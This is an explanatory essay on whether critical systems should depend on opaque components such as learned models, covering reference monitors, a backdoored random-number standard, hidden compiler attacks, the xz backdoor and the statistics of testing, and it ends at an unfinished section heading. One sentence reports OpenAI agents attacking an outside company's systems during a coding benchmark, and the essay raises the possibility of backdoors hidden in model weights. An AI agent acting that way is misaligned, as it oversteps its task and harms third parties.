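# Should Security-Critical Systems Rely on Components Whose Behaviour Is Not Understood?

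## What does it mean to rely on a component, and to understand it?

A critical system is one whose failure or subversion could cause deaths, major loss or the loss of an essential service. Examples include flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems and many medical devices. Engineers build these systems from components, including processors, operating systems, ordinary programs and, increasingly, learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than rules a person wrote. Security engineers have long held that the parts a critical system depends on should be simple enough to analyse. Learned models are not, yet engineers now use them in aviation, road vehicles, medicine, infrastructure and computer security. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on what "rely on" and "understand" mean, and people in the field use both terms loosely.

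### Trusted, trustworthy and the trusted computing base

In everyday speech "trusted" is praise, but in security engineering a component is trusted if its failure can break the system's security, whether or not it deserves the trust. It is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will behave as required. If a bank allows one clerk to release payments of any size, that clerk is trusted, because a dishonest clerk could empty the accounts. A clerk who sells access to thieves is still trusted in this sense, but is not trustworthy.

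Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook on computer security, calls a system trustworthy if it does everything its users expect and nothing they don't, despite attacks, operator errors and failing parts, and if there is a compelling reason to believe that it will. Engineers call the work of supplying that reason assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define assurance as justifying a claim that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only at a very low stated rate, such as once in a million demands. A good track record can be evidence for such a claim about future behaviour.

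Suppose the bank adopts a rule that two managers must approve every payment above a million dollars. A short statement like this, about what a system must protect and how, is a security policy. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. Here it includes the program that counts approvals, the login system that identifies the managers, the operating system that stops other programs from altering either of them, and the processor they all run on. It does not include the program that draws the monthly charts. Even if that program crashes, prints nonsense or is taken over by an attacker, a payment of two million dollars will still need approval from two managers, as long as the operating system confines the program.

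The boundary depends on the policy. If the bank adds a second rule, that balances must stay secret, a chart program that reads every balance and can send files out of the building is now inside the boundary. Engineers need to examine every part inside, so they try to keep the base small. The classic design for this is the reference monitor, a small component that checks every request for access.

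### Accidents and opponents

Safety concerns accidents, whereas security concerns an opponent. In Bloomfield and Rushby's strict distinction, security is about what the environment does to the system, while dependability in the narrow sense is about what the system does to its environment. They treat the two together for most purposes, which is sensible because a hacked infusion pump can kill a patient just as a broken one can.

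The strength of the evidence depends heavily on who chooses the inputs. Suppose a component gives a dangerous output on one input in a billion. If the inputs come from weather and traffic, the component may run for years before anyone sees the fault. An opponent who finds the bad input can send it repeatedly, whenever they choose. A failure rate measured in ordinary use is therefore real evidence about safety but much weaker evidence about security.

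### Four senses of "understood"

No one has ever understood a large computer system completely. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) calls partial understanding the permanent condition of security work and distinguishes several kinds. Structural understanding is knowing the parts and how they connect, behavioural understanding is knowing what the system does under stated conditions, and causal understanding is knowing why a particular outcome occurred. Assurance understanding is knowing what evidence supports a bounded degree of trust.

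Dykstra counts both testing and mathematical proof as sources of behavioural understanding. For deciding whether to rely on a component it helps to pull those two apart, because they support very different claims. That gives four things that people may mean when they call a component understood:

- Someone can read the whole of it, whether it consists of program text, circuit drawings or weights.
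- Someone can explain why the design works.
- Someone has proved that it has certain stated properties.
- People can predict its behaviour from experience with it.

A sorting routine, a short program that puts a list in order, meets every criterion. One common version takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those already handled. The code is about ten lines long, and the explanation of why it works is nearly as short: the handled part of the list is in order after every step, so when no items remain the whole list is in order. That explanation can readily be turned into a proof that the output is in order and contains exactly the items that came in. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the definition. Decades of use have also made the behaviour of such routines entirely familiar.

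The argument about the handled part of the list holds for lists of every length. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) contrasts ordinary algorithms in this respect with neural networks trained to imitate them. On a standard benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms, where networks train on inputs of at most 16 items and are tested on 64, they usually lose accuracy as the inputs grow. In one task, picking the item of highest priority from a set, the networks made errors of a few thousandths of the priority range, which had no visible effect among 16 items but determined the result among thousands. The paper also presents a network component that stays exact far beyond its training sizes, so the weakness is avoidable. But it did not show up on small inputs, and a proof that the network worked for inputs of every size would have had to rule it out.

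A commercial processor is somewhere in the middle. Its buyers usually cannot read the design, but the maker's engineers can, though each knows only a portion of it. They can explain why a given unit works because people designed it for stated reasons. Makers prove properties of selected parts, such as the arithmetic circuits, and rely on testing for much of the rest. The strongest evidence comes from experience, since enormous numbers of identical chips run all kinds of programs. Most of what a buyer knows about a processor comes from that experience, along with some confidence that people at the company can explain the design.

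Large language models, the learned models behind today's chatbots and coding agents, are harder to classify, and doing so requires some idea of what is inside them.

### How a neural network computes

A neural network is a large arrangement of small calculations. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function that is not a straight line. The course notes *Neural Networks* (2026) write this as

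h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias and f the non-linear function. A common choice for f, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The function matters because weighted sums of weighted sums are only more weighted sums; without f, stacking neurons would add nothing.

Neurons are usually arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Large modern networks typically have dozens or even hundreds of layers, according to Aalto University's *Basics of neural networks*. In a language model, the first layer receives numbers that represent words or pieces of words, and the last produces a score for each word or piece that might come next.

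A complete network can be very small. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to explain neural networks mathematically, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks. One task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, which in a list of two is the position of the smaller number. ARC's researchers built a network by hand that does this perfectly with two neurons, A and B, and no biases. The numbers arrive one at a time. At each step, A takes the new number, subtracts its own previous value and adds B's previous value. B does the same calculation with every sign reversed. ReLU then turns any negative result into zero.

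If the inputs are 3 and then 5, A holds 3 after the first number, and B computes −3, which becomes 0. After the second, A holds 5 − 3 + 0 = 2, and B computes −5 + 3 − 0 = −2, which becomes 0. The score for the first position is A − B = 2 and the score for the second is B − A = −2, so the first position wins, which is where the 3 was. This always works because A ends up holding the amount, if any, by which the second number exceeds the first, and B holds the amount, if any, by which the first exceeds the second. Someone can read this network, explain it and prove it correct in an afternoon.

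### How training sets the weights

Nobody sets the weights of a useful network by hand. They begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, compare the weights to knobs. The training program runs the network on examples and computes a single number for the error, the distance between the outputs and the desired outputs. It then works out, for each knob, how much the error would rise or fall if that knob went up by a tiny amount, and moves every knob slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

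new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in weight)

If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.002, the rate is 2, and with a step size of 0.01 the program lowers the weight by 0.02. It does this for all the weights, then repeats the process on more examples. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of a text, and the error is large when the model gave the actual next piece a low probability. Further rounds of training reward answers that the developers prefer.

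During training, no one decides what a particular weight is for. Each weight gets its value through small changes that reduce the error on the examples. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that, as a result, the company designs the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge from them.

### Why having every weight is not enough

ARC also trained a ten-weight network on the two-number task, with the same shape as the hand-built one. The trained network has the same pattern of plus and minus signs, but the values that should cancel exactly do so only to about one part in 2,000, so it picks the wrong number about once in 13,000 random pairs. ARC deduced this error rate from the weights by dividing the plane of all possible pairs into six regions, in each of which the network reduces to a simple linear formula, and checking each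 formula. The errors all lie in a thin sliver of the plane where the two numbers are almost equal.

The sliver also makes the source of the inputs important. With random pairs, the network is right 12,999 times in 13,000, but an opponent who has the weights can work out where the sliver lies and make the network fail on every attempt by choosing pairs from inside it.

This method does not scale. The number of regions grows exponentially as a network gets deeper, and the largest network that ARC considered more or less fully understood had 32 weights. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but they did not manage to understand it fully. They could say what some of its sixteen neurons do (one approximately holds the largest number seen up to the step before last), but most of the others have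 too many strong connections to be interpreted in the same way. ARC's standard is strict. To meet it, researchers must deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy from the weights, and the estimate must be at least as good as one obtained by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. Researchers can know quite a lot about a network without meeting that standard. But a claim that a component will never do some particular thing requires about this kind of knowledge, which ARC's researchers lacked even for this small network.

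Large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters (weights and biases), as Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025) notes. Someone who has all of them can compute the model's output for any given input by running the model. But this gives no general statement about the inputs that no one has run, and there are far too many possible inputs to run them all. Alan Turing anticipated something like this in 1948, when he remarked that such machines can behave "in a very complicated manner when the number of units is large". *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2020) uses the remark as an epigraph.

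Observing a component's behaviour does not reveal its mechanism. The experiments in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) included thirty small networks that all scored 100% on the same task. The experimenters transplanted activity from a run on one input into a run on another to find the smallest group of components that carried the information the task depends on. The group had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. The score alone was therefore not enough to determine which mechanism a network had, or how that mechanism would behave on unfamiliar inputs.

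The maker of a large language model can literally read all of it, and so can anyone else if the maker publishes the weights. Engineers can follow the ordinary code that runs the model, but as Dykstra points out, understanding the code that invokes a model is different from understanding what the model does. People can explain how the layers are arranged and how the model was trained, but only fragments of how it produces a particular answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". No developer offers a proof that its large language model will never reveal a password it has read.

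Developers have to rely on their experience with large language models, which is extensive. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI companies test a model much as one would test a person, by giving it a task and watching. This works well enough that many people use the models daily, but it doesn't rule out surprises. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had been given a coding benchmark to solve attacked an outside company's systems instead. Large language models are opaque in the sense that matters for critical systems, because nobody can explain or predict their behaviour well enough to say what they will never do.

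### Two forms of the question

People who argue about AI in critical systems often confuse whether a system should be allowed to contain an opaque component at all with whether its security should be allowed to depend on one. These questions can have different answers.

Suppose the bank uses a language model to summarise payment requests. If the approval program still requires two managers to approve every large payment, whatever the model writes, then the bank is using an opaque component without placing it in the trusted computing base for that rule. If the bank lets the model approve payments itself, it is part of that trusted computing base. The case is less clear if the managers read only the model's summary before approving a payment. The program still enforces the rule about two approvals, but the rule's purpose, to stop fraudulent payments, now depends on the model, and a diagram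 of the system would not show this dependence.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two corresponding strategies. The trustworthiness perspective aims to build assurance for the learned model itself through careful training, analysis and testing. They prefer the dependability perspective, which places as little trust in the model as possible and surrounds it with guards, simpler components that check or limit what it does. They regard the two as ends of a spectrum because guards can need learned models too. For example, a guard that keeps a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to locate them, and the best available way to do that is usually another learned model.

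## Why does security engineering ask for components that can be understood?

The demand for components that can be understood grew out of a problem at the US Air Force. In the early 1970s computers were expensive, so many people shared each one, and the Air Force wanted people with Top Secret clearance to share machines with people who had no clearance. Many of these users wrote and ran their own programs, so the operating system had to keep each program away from data its owner had no right to see. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of specialists that no commercial system could do this against a user who was trying to break in.

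Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) reports that most systems at the time gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones. Their designers had planned for mistakes rather than attacks. One worry was the trap door, hidden code that does nothing until someone types a unique string of characters that ordinary users would never type by chance.

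### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel proposed moving security decisions out of the rest of the operating system and into one place. The rules for these decisions can be pictured as a table with a row for every user and program and a column for every file and device. Each cell lists what that user or program may do with that file or device, such as read or write to it. A reference monitor checks every attempted access against the table and blocks whatever the table does not allow.

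Anderson set three conditions on any mechanism that does this checking. It must be tamperproof, since an attacker who can alter it can get any answer they want. Every access must go through it. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same conditions. The mechanism must also be small enough to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case, and the Air Force has no basis for certifying the system.

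GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, met none of these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitoring. But a program that wanted to read or write a file had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. If GCOS III itself is treated as the checker, it was far too large to analyse, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. It was not tamperproof either, since testers had broken into it several times.

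In *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, Weissman had already described isolating the security mechanism from the rest of a system so that people could scrutinise it. Weissman later sat on Anderson's panel.

### Economy of mechanism

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT published eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, which Levchenko reproduces in *Principles* (2017), a set of lecture slides. The first, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as small and simple as possible. That is good advice for any program, but Saltzer and Schroeder gave a reason specific to protection. Normal use does not reveal a mistake that lets people in where they should not be, because ordinary users do not try to open things they have no right to open. Finding such mistakes requires inspecting the software line by line and the hardware by eye, which is feasible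 only when there is little to inspect.

Saltzer and Schroeder advised refusing every access that no rule permits because of the same asymmetry. A mistake in such a mechanism tends to refuse a legitimate request, and the user complains. If a mechanism instead permits everything that no rule forbids, a mistake tends to let in an intruder, who won't complain. They also recommended publishing the design so that many reviewers could examine it and sceptical buyers could judge it for themselves. They acknowledged that people accustomed to military security often disagreed, because they thought a secret design makes an attack harder.

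Programmers still break the rule about size, often without noticing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes a case in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote servers. In October 2026, Anthropic's model Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code in OpenSSH that strangers could reach before logging in, even if the administrator had excluded that algorithm. The program processed a visitor's key before checking whether it should accept keys of that type. The maintainers moved the check, Claude found two ways around the new version, and a further release closed them and cut the code reachable before login by about a fifth. This was worthwhile whether or not anyone had found a flaw in the 4,500 lines. Anthropic argues, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Claude flags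 nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* (2026), that closing off unnecessary code reduces the risk from all its unknown flaws at once.

### From principles to grades

The US Department of Defense turned these ideas into a grading scheme, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which most people called the Orange Book after its cover. In *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, a participant's account, Schafer recalls that earlier drafts were powder blue, white and olive green, and that the final draft of August 1983 was orange.

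The grades ran from D, for systems that met no higher grade, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. From B3 upwards, a system had to contain a reference monitor, and its builders had to exclude from the monitor anything that protection did not need. A1, called verified design, required essentially the same security functions as B3 but much stronger evidence. The builders had to write the security policy as a mathematical model, write a formal specification of the design, and show by a combination of formal and informal argument that the specification obeyed the model. They needed only an informal argument to show that the code matched the specification. The first proof to cover the code of a whole operating system kernel came in 2009, with seL4.

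Very few products reached A1. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years building a system to meet it and cancelled the project in 1990, before putting the system on general sale.

During the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, which have seven evaluation assurance levels. Ordinary commercial operating systems have mostly stopped at level 4, where evaluators examine the design, see source code and look for weaknesses. At level 6 developers must also show that the internal structure is no more complex than necessary, which is close to Anderson's condition about size. Level 7 is the rough successor to A1 and requires a formal specification and a formal description of the high-level design. The levels measure how closely evaluators have examined a stated set of claims, so a product with a high level and narrow claims may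 protect its users less than one with a lower level and broader claims.

### The argument in steps

These texts share a line of reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. An attacker needs only one flaw and will search for it.
2. Ordinary use does not reveal flaws that only an attacker would trigger.
3. If a search for flaws finds nothing, there may still be flaws that the searchers missed.
4. So good evidence that an attacker cannot subvert a component has to come from reasoning about everything the component can do, including things nobody asked it to do.
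5. People can reason this way only about small and simple components.
6. So the components that a system's security depends on should be small and simple.

Groups of testers known as tiger teams had been breaking into computers to demonstrate their weaknesses, and none had yet failed. Anderson wrote that if a team did fail, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown. Saltzer and Schroeder traced the difficulty to the fact that the requirement is negative. A payment system must never pay the wrong person, and no number of demonstrations can show that it never will, though one is enough to show that it can pay.

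The argument is most open to challenge where it goes from requiring that a component can be reasoned about to requiring that people can do the reasoning. A proof checker or an AI system might be able to analyse a component that is too large for any person to follow. The conclusion also applies only to the trusted computing base, not to every component in the system.

### Two unexplained numbers

Security software needs random numbers to make its keys. Computers usually get them from a generator, a program that stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long stream. An attacker who can predict the stream can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST, the US standards agency, approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had championed. The method was short and entirely public, but the standard gave the values of its two constants, P and Q, without explaining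 how they were chosen.

The real generator works with points on an elliptic curve, but powers and remainders can illustrate the problem just as well. Suppose that every result is the remainder after division by 23, and that the constants are Q = 5 and P = 10. The generator holds a secret number s, called its state. At each step it calculates

output = Qˢ

next state = Pˢ

If the state is 7, the output is 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 17. The next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. Outsiders see only the 17. But the person who chose the constants may know that P = Q³, since 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. That person can cube the output: 17³ = 4,913, which leaves 14, the supposedly secret next state. This always works, because

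output³ = (Qˢ)³ = (Q³)ˢ = Pˢ = next state

From the 14 it is easy to calculate the next output, 13, and all the outputs after that.

With numbers this small, anyone can find the exponent 3 by trial. In the real generator the constants have coordinates of up to 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the hidden relation from them. But someone who picks the secret number first can quickly calculate a pair of constants to match. The real generator also omits 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer little time.

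Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They did not claim that anyone had the secret number, and nobody could tell from the constants whether anyone did. In 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. That September NIST advised against using the generator, and it later removed the generator from the standard. Juniper Networks had been using Dual_EC_DRBG in firewalls with its own Q. Intruders replaced that Q in 2012, and Juniper did not disclose the unauthorised code until December 2015.

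A programmer who checked an implementation of Dual_EC_DRBG against the standard would have found nothing wrong. Anyone could read the whole design, but outsiders could not explain all of it because the standard gave no reason for two of its constants. Careful designers now derive such constants by a public recipe, such as from the digits of π, which leaves little room to choose constants with a secret relation between them. The weights of a large learned model also have no stated reasons, which raises a similar worry that the model could contain a backdoor.

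### Clean source code, compromised program

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write and reviewers read into machine code, which computers run but few people ever look at. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how to hide an attack in machine code that does not appear in the source code in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 lecture on receiving the Turing Award.

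The attack depends on the fact that programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it translates, and use the old version of the compiler to compile the new one. It goes as follows:

1. The attacker adds some lines to the compiler's source code. When the altered compiler translates the login program, it inserts an extra password that only the attacker knows.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see those lines. So the attacker adds more, which make the compiler insert both sets of additions whenever it translates a compiler.
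3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the resulting compiler, and deletes all the additions from the source code.

Reviewers can now read the source code of both the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. If a suspicious administrator rebuilds the compiler from its clean source code, the installed compiler puts the additions back. The rebuilt compiler then inserts the password into the login program as before.

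Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force security review of Multics, an early shared operating system. In 1972 Anderson had already asked for compilers that were certified free of trap doors, or whose output someone could check independently. In 2005 David Wheeler described a practical way to do such a check. The tester compiles the compiler's clean source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the final output bit by bit with the suspect compiler. If the two match, the suspect compiler contains nothing that is missing from its source code, unless the unrelated compiler carries the same attack. The check works only if compiling the same source code always gives identical output.

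The xz backdoor of 2024 also exploited a difference between what people read and what computers run. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of xz Utils, compression software found on most Linux systems. Jia Tan hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged releases but not in the public repository where reviewers would normally look. The backdoor would have let its owner run commands on many servers through OpenSSH. Ordinary use exposed it only because it slowed logins by about half a second. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed the delay and found the backdoor in March 2024, before most systems had installed the affected versions.

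### Inspected components also fail

Sceptics can object that serious flaws keep turning up in small, important components even though people have been inspecting them for decades. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) provides good recent evidence for this. It concerns cases where software breaks its invariants, the often unwritten rules that govern how it should work.

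Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes a flaw that Claude found when reviewing the code of Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that checks other software before the machine runs it. The flaw was in the update process and could let Caliptra run unverified firmware, which a root of trust is supposed to prevent. Claude also found more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel, by attempting informal proofs that the code obeys its rules. Some of these bugs may be harmless to security, because a mistake in a verifier can make it reject safe programs rather than accept dangerous ones.

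Caliptra and pKVM, the component that isolates virtual machines from one another on Android devices, are fairer tests of the advice to keep things small than the eBPF verifier, which has more than 20,000 lines of code. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026), researchers had an AI agent write precise specifications for pKVM and used them to look for violations. They found four substantial, previously unknown bugs, including some that could corrupt the component's own memory. Flaws can also survive for a long time. In *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), Anthropic's researchers reported finding one in EDK II, the open-source project on which most server firmware is based.

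These cases show that being able to read a component is a weak form of understanding. Human reviewers may never have looked at the relevant lines, or may have read them without knowing which rule to check. Anthropic's experiments suggest that the second problem matters a great deal, at least for AI reviewers. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs that contained 21 known bugs. When the model had to work out the rules for itself, it found 11 of them through code review. When the researchers stated the rule that each bug broke, it found 20 through code review and all 21 through informal proofs. A component seems to be much easier to inspect when someone has written down what it must never do.

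People are also slow to review and fix flaws. Anthropic (2026), which keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, describes human review as the step that limits the pace. By November 2, 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as genuine. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including some that no firm had reviewed, and the maintainers had fixed 629, about one in eight.

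These findings undermine the common shortcut of trusting a component because it is short, public and old. They do not refute the argument for small and simple components, in which analysis is necessary for confidence but not sufficient. Readable code also has an advantage when inspection comes late. Once Claude had pointed out the flaw in Caliptra, Caliptra's developers could find the faulty step, correct it and check the correction.

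AI reviewers may make up for some of the shortage of human attention. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the 21 bugs without help, although recent models had memorized many of the older ones from their training data. It found five of the nine bugs that no model had memorized. People can confirm a bug that such a reviewer finds, but they can't conclude that the code is free of bugs when it finds none, much as Anderson couldn't conclude that a system was secure because a tiger team had failed to break into it.

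## Why can testing not replace understanding?

Testing that finds no flaws cannot rule them out, but a long run without failures is still evidence, and we can measure its strength statistically. That evidence is often enough for everyday products, but it falls short by a factor of thousands or more for the most critical systems, even when nobody is attacking them.

### A billion hours

Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely must be so unlikely that none is expected in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that lifetime at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which makes the limit roughly one such failure in a billion flight hours.

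Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much testing it would take to show that a program meets such a limit. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about the program except that it has run for n hours without failing. If the program fails at random at some constant but unknown rate, each good hour makes the high rates less believable. Averaging over all possible rates, weighted by how believable each one still is, gives

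chance of no failure in the next t hours = n / (n + t)

The observer should give a system even odds of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. To have even a 50% chance of a billion more, the observer must already have watched a billion, which takes about 114,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running side by side.

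The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached much the same conclusion with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a limit ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and ten copies on test, about as many as they thought a budget would allow. The expected wait for the first failure would be 114,155 years.

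If a component fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to about 5% when p is 3/n. So after n random tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule of thumb to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular disaster can say only that its risk is probably below 3%. Showing with the same confidence that a component fails on fewer than one in a billion inputs would take about three billion tests without a failure.

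The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles, so showing that a self-driving car is no worse takes roughly 300 million miles without a death. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a more exact figure of 275 million.

Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

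Computers have become much faster since then, and in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation now allows far more testing. They also say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong is itself correct. If a simulator never puts ice on a sensor, a billion simulated hours will not show how the system handles ice. Tests that resemble one another also provide less evidence than their number suggests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases in which a cautious assessor who cannot rule out such resemblance should grow less confident as successful tests accumulate.

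### What examining the design adds

Airliners nevertheless have a very good safety record. The n / (n + t) formula is for an observer with no other knowledge, whereas the engineers who certify an aircraft have examined its requirements, design and code. This examination does not directly give a failure rate, but it can justify some confidence that the program contains no dangerous faults, and a program without faults will not fail however long it runs.

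Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, express this as

chance of surviving n flights = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

where P is the probability that the program has no dangerous fault, and q is the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays where it is. If P is 99%, the chance of surviving a billion flights is still at least 99%.

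Nobody knows q. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible value of q before the tests and revises those probabilities afterwards, but so many numbers are hard to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor supplies only P, then takes the result least favourable to the system across all possibilities for q.

Suppose that engineers who have examined a system are 93% confident that it has no dangerous fault, and it then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. They want to know whether it will survive another 100,000. If it is faulty, a high failure rate would probably have shown up in the test, and a very low one would probably cause no trouble in the next 100,000 hours. The worst case lies in between, at about one failure per 41,000 hours. A system that bad has a 78% chance of passing the test, followed by a 91% chance of failing later.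 The calculation is

chance of a later failure = (0.07 × 0.78 × 0.91) / (0.93 + 0.07 × 0.78) ≈ 0.05

The chance that the system fails after passing the test is the chance that it is faulty, passes and then fails, divided by the chance that it passes at all. On this calculation, the engineers can be about 95% confident that the system will run for the next 100,000 hours without failing. An observer with no prior knowledge would put the chance of that at one in eleven.

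This is the basis for Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that, given good prior confidence, each hour of testing supports about ten further hours. The multiplier depends heavily on that prior confidence. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence and wants to end at 95% gets only a fifth of an hour for each hour tested, according to Bishop and colleagues' figures. The engineers in the example were already at least 93% confident, before the test began, that there would be no failure in the 100,000 hours. Ten thousand hours of testing added about two percentage points, so nearly all their confidence came from examining the design.

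A number like 93% could come from the track record of a development method. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that if a method has succeeded in all of n similar projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 93% this way, a developer would need thirteen earlier projects that had all proved extremely reliable in service, which few developers have. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was even collecting figures on how often "proved" properties of programs later turned out to be false.

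Software checking has a mixed record. Bishop and colleagues report that the early Space Shuttle software, which was expensive and carefully checked, had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy itself because of its control software. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the software against its safety requirements. The accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, came from earlier mistakes in setting those requirements. Examiners seem to be very good at checking that a program meets its written requirements, but less good at noticing when those requirements are dangerous.

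None of this helps much with a component that nobody can examine in a way that explains its behaviour. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial prior confidence that a self-driving car for ordinary roads is free of dangerous faults, partly because learned models perform its key functions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that testing such models from the outside gives very low confidence. Without a strong prior, the assessor can conclude little more than the n / (n + t) formula allows.

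### Starting with a small fleet

Even with a tenfold multiplier, a feasible test falls short of a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is bootstrapping, or letting a system into service in stages. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few have been built. With good prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to support that first year. If it passes without a failure, those 100,000 hours become evidence for a second year with more aircraft and more flying hours, and so on.

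Past operating experience supports predictions for less time when a fleet is growing than when its size is fixed. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, a prediction covering ten times the operating hours so far lasts only about 2.3 times the calendar time already elapsed. If production suddenly speeds up, that period shrinks, and managers may have to slow production until the fleet has accumulated more operating hours.

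Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, objects that schemes like this expose the first users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but reply that the practice is still ethical, because the estimated risk is tolerable from the first day and falls from there. They also say that Koopman objects to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, and accepts it when it starts from justified confidence in the design. But Koopman's slides *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) list both "probably perfect" arguments and phased deployment among the schemes that "won't work the way you hope they will".

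The reply is only as good as the initial confidence, and there is a simple way to see how much depends on it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system whose makers claim one accident in a billion uses. Assessors are 99% sure that the claim is right and think that, if it is wrong, the rate is at worst one in a thousand. The risk on the next use is then at most

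0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Lowering the claimed rate to one in a trillion would make no visible difference to the first passengers. They would benefit much more from better evidence that the claim is right. So bootstrapping looks like a sensible way to expand the use of a system that people have examined well, and a poor substitute for examining it.

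Relying on testing also requires the future to resemble the past. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines the case of a self-driving car that moves to new conditions. In a numerical example with 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, adding 1,000 from the old conditions raised confidence from 84% to about 90%, and the benefit was levelling off by then. A software update raises a similar problem because the good record belongs to the old version.

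### When an opponent picks the input

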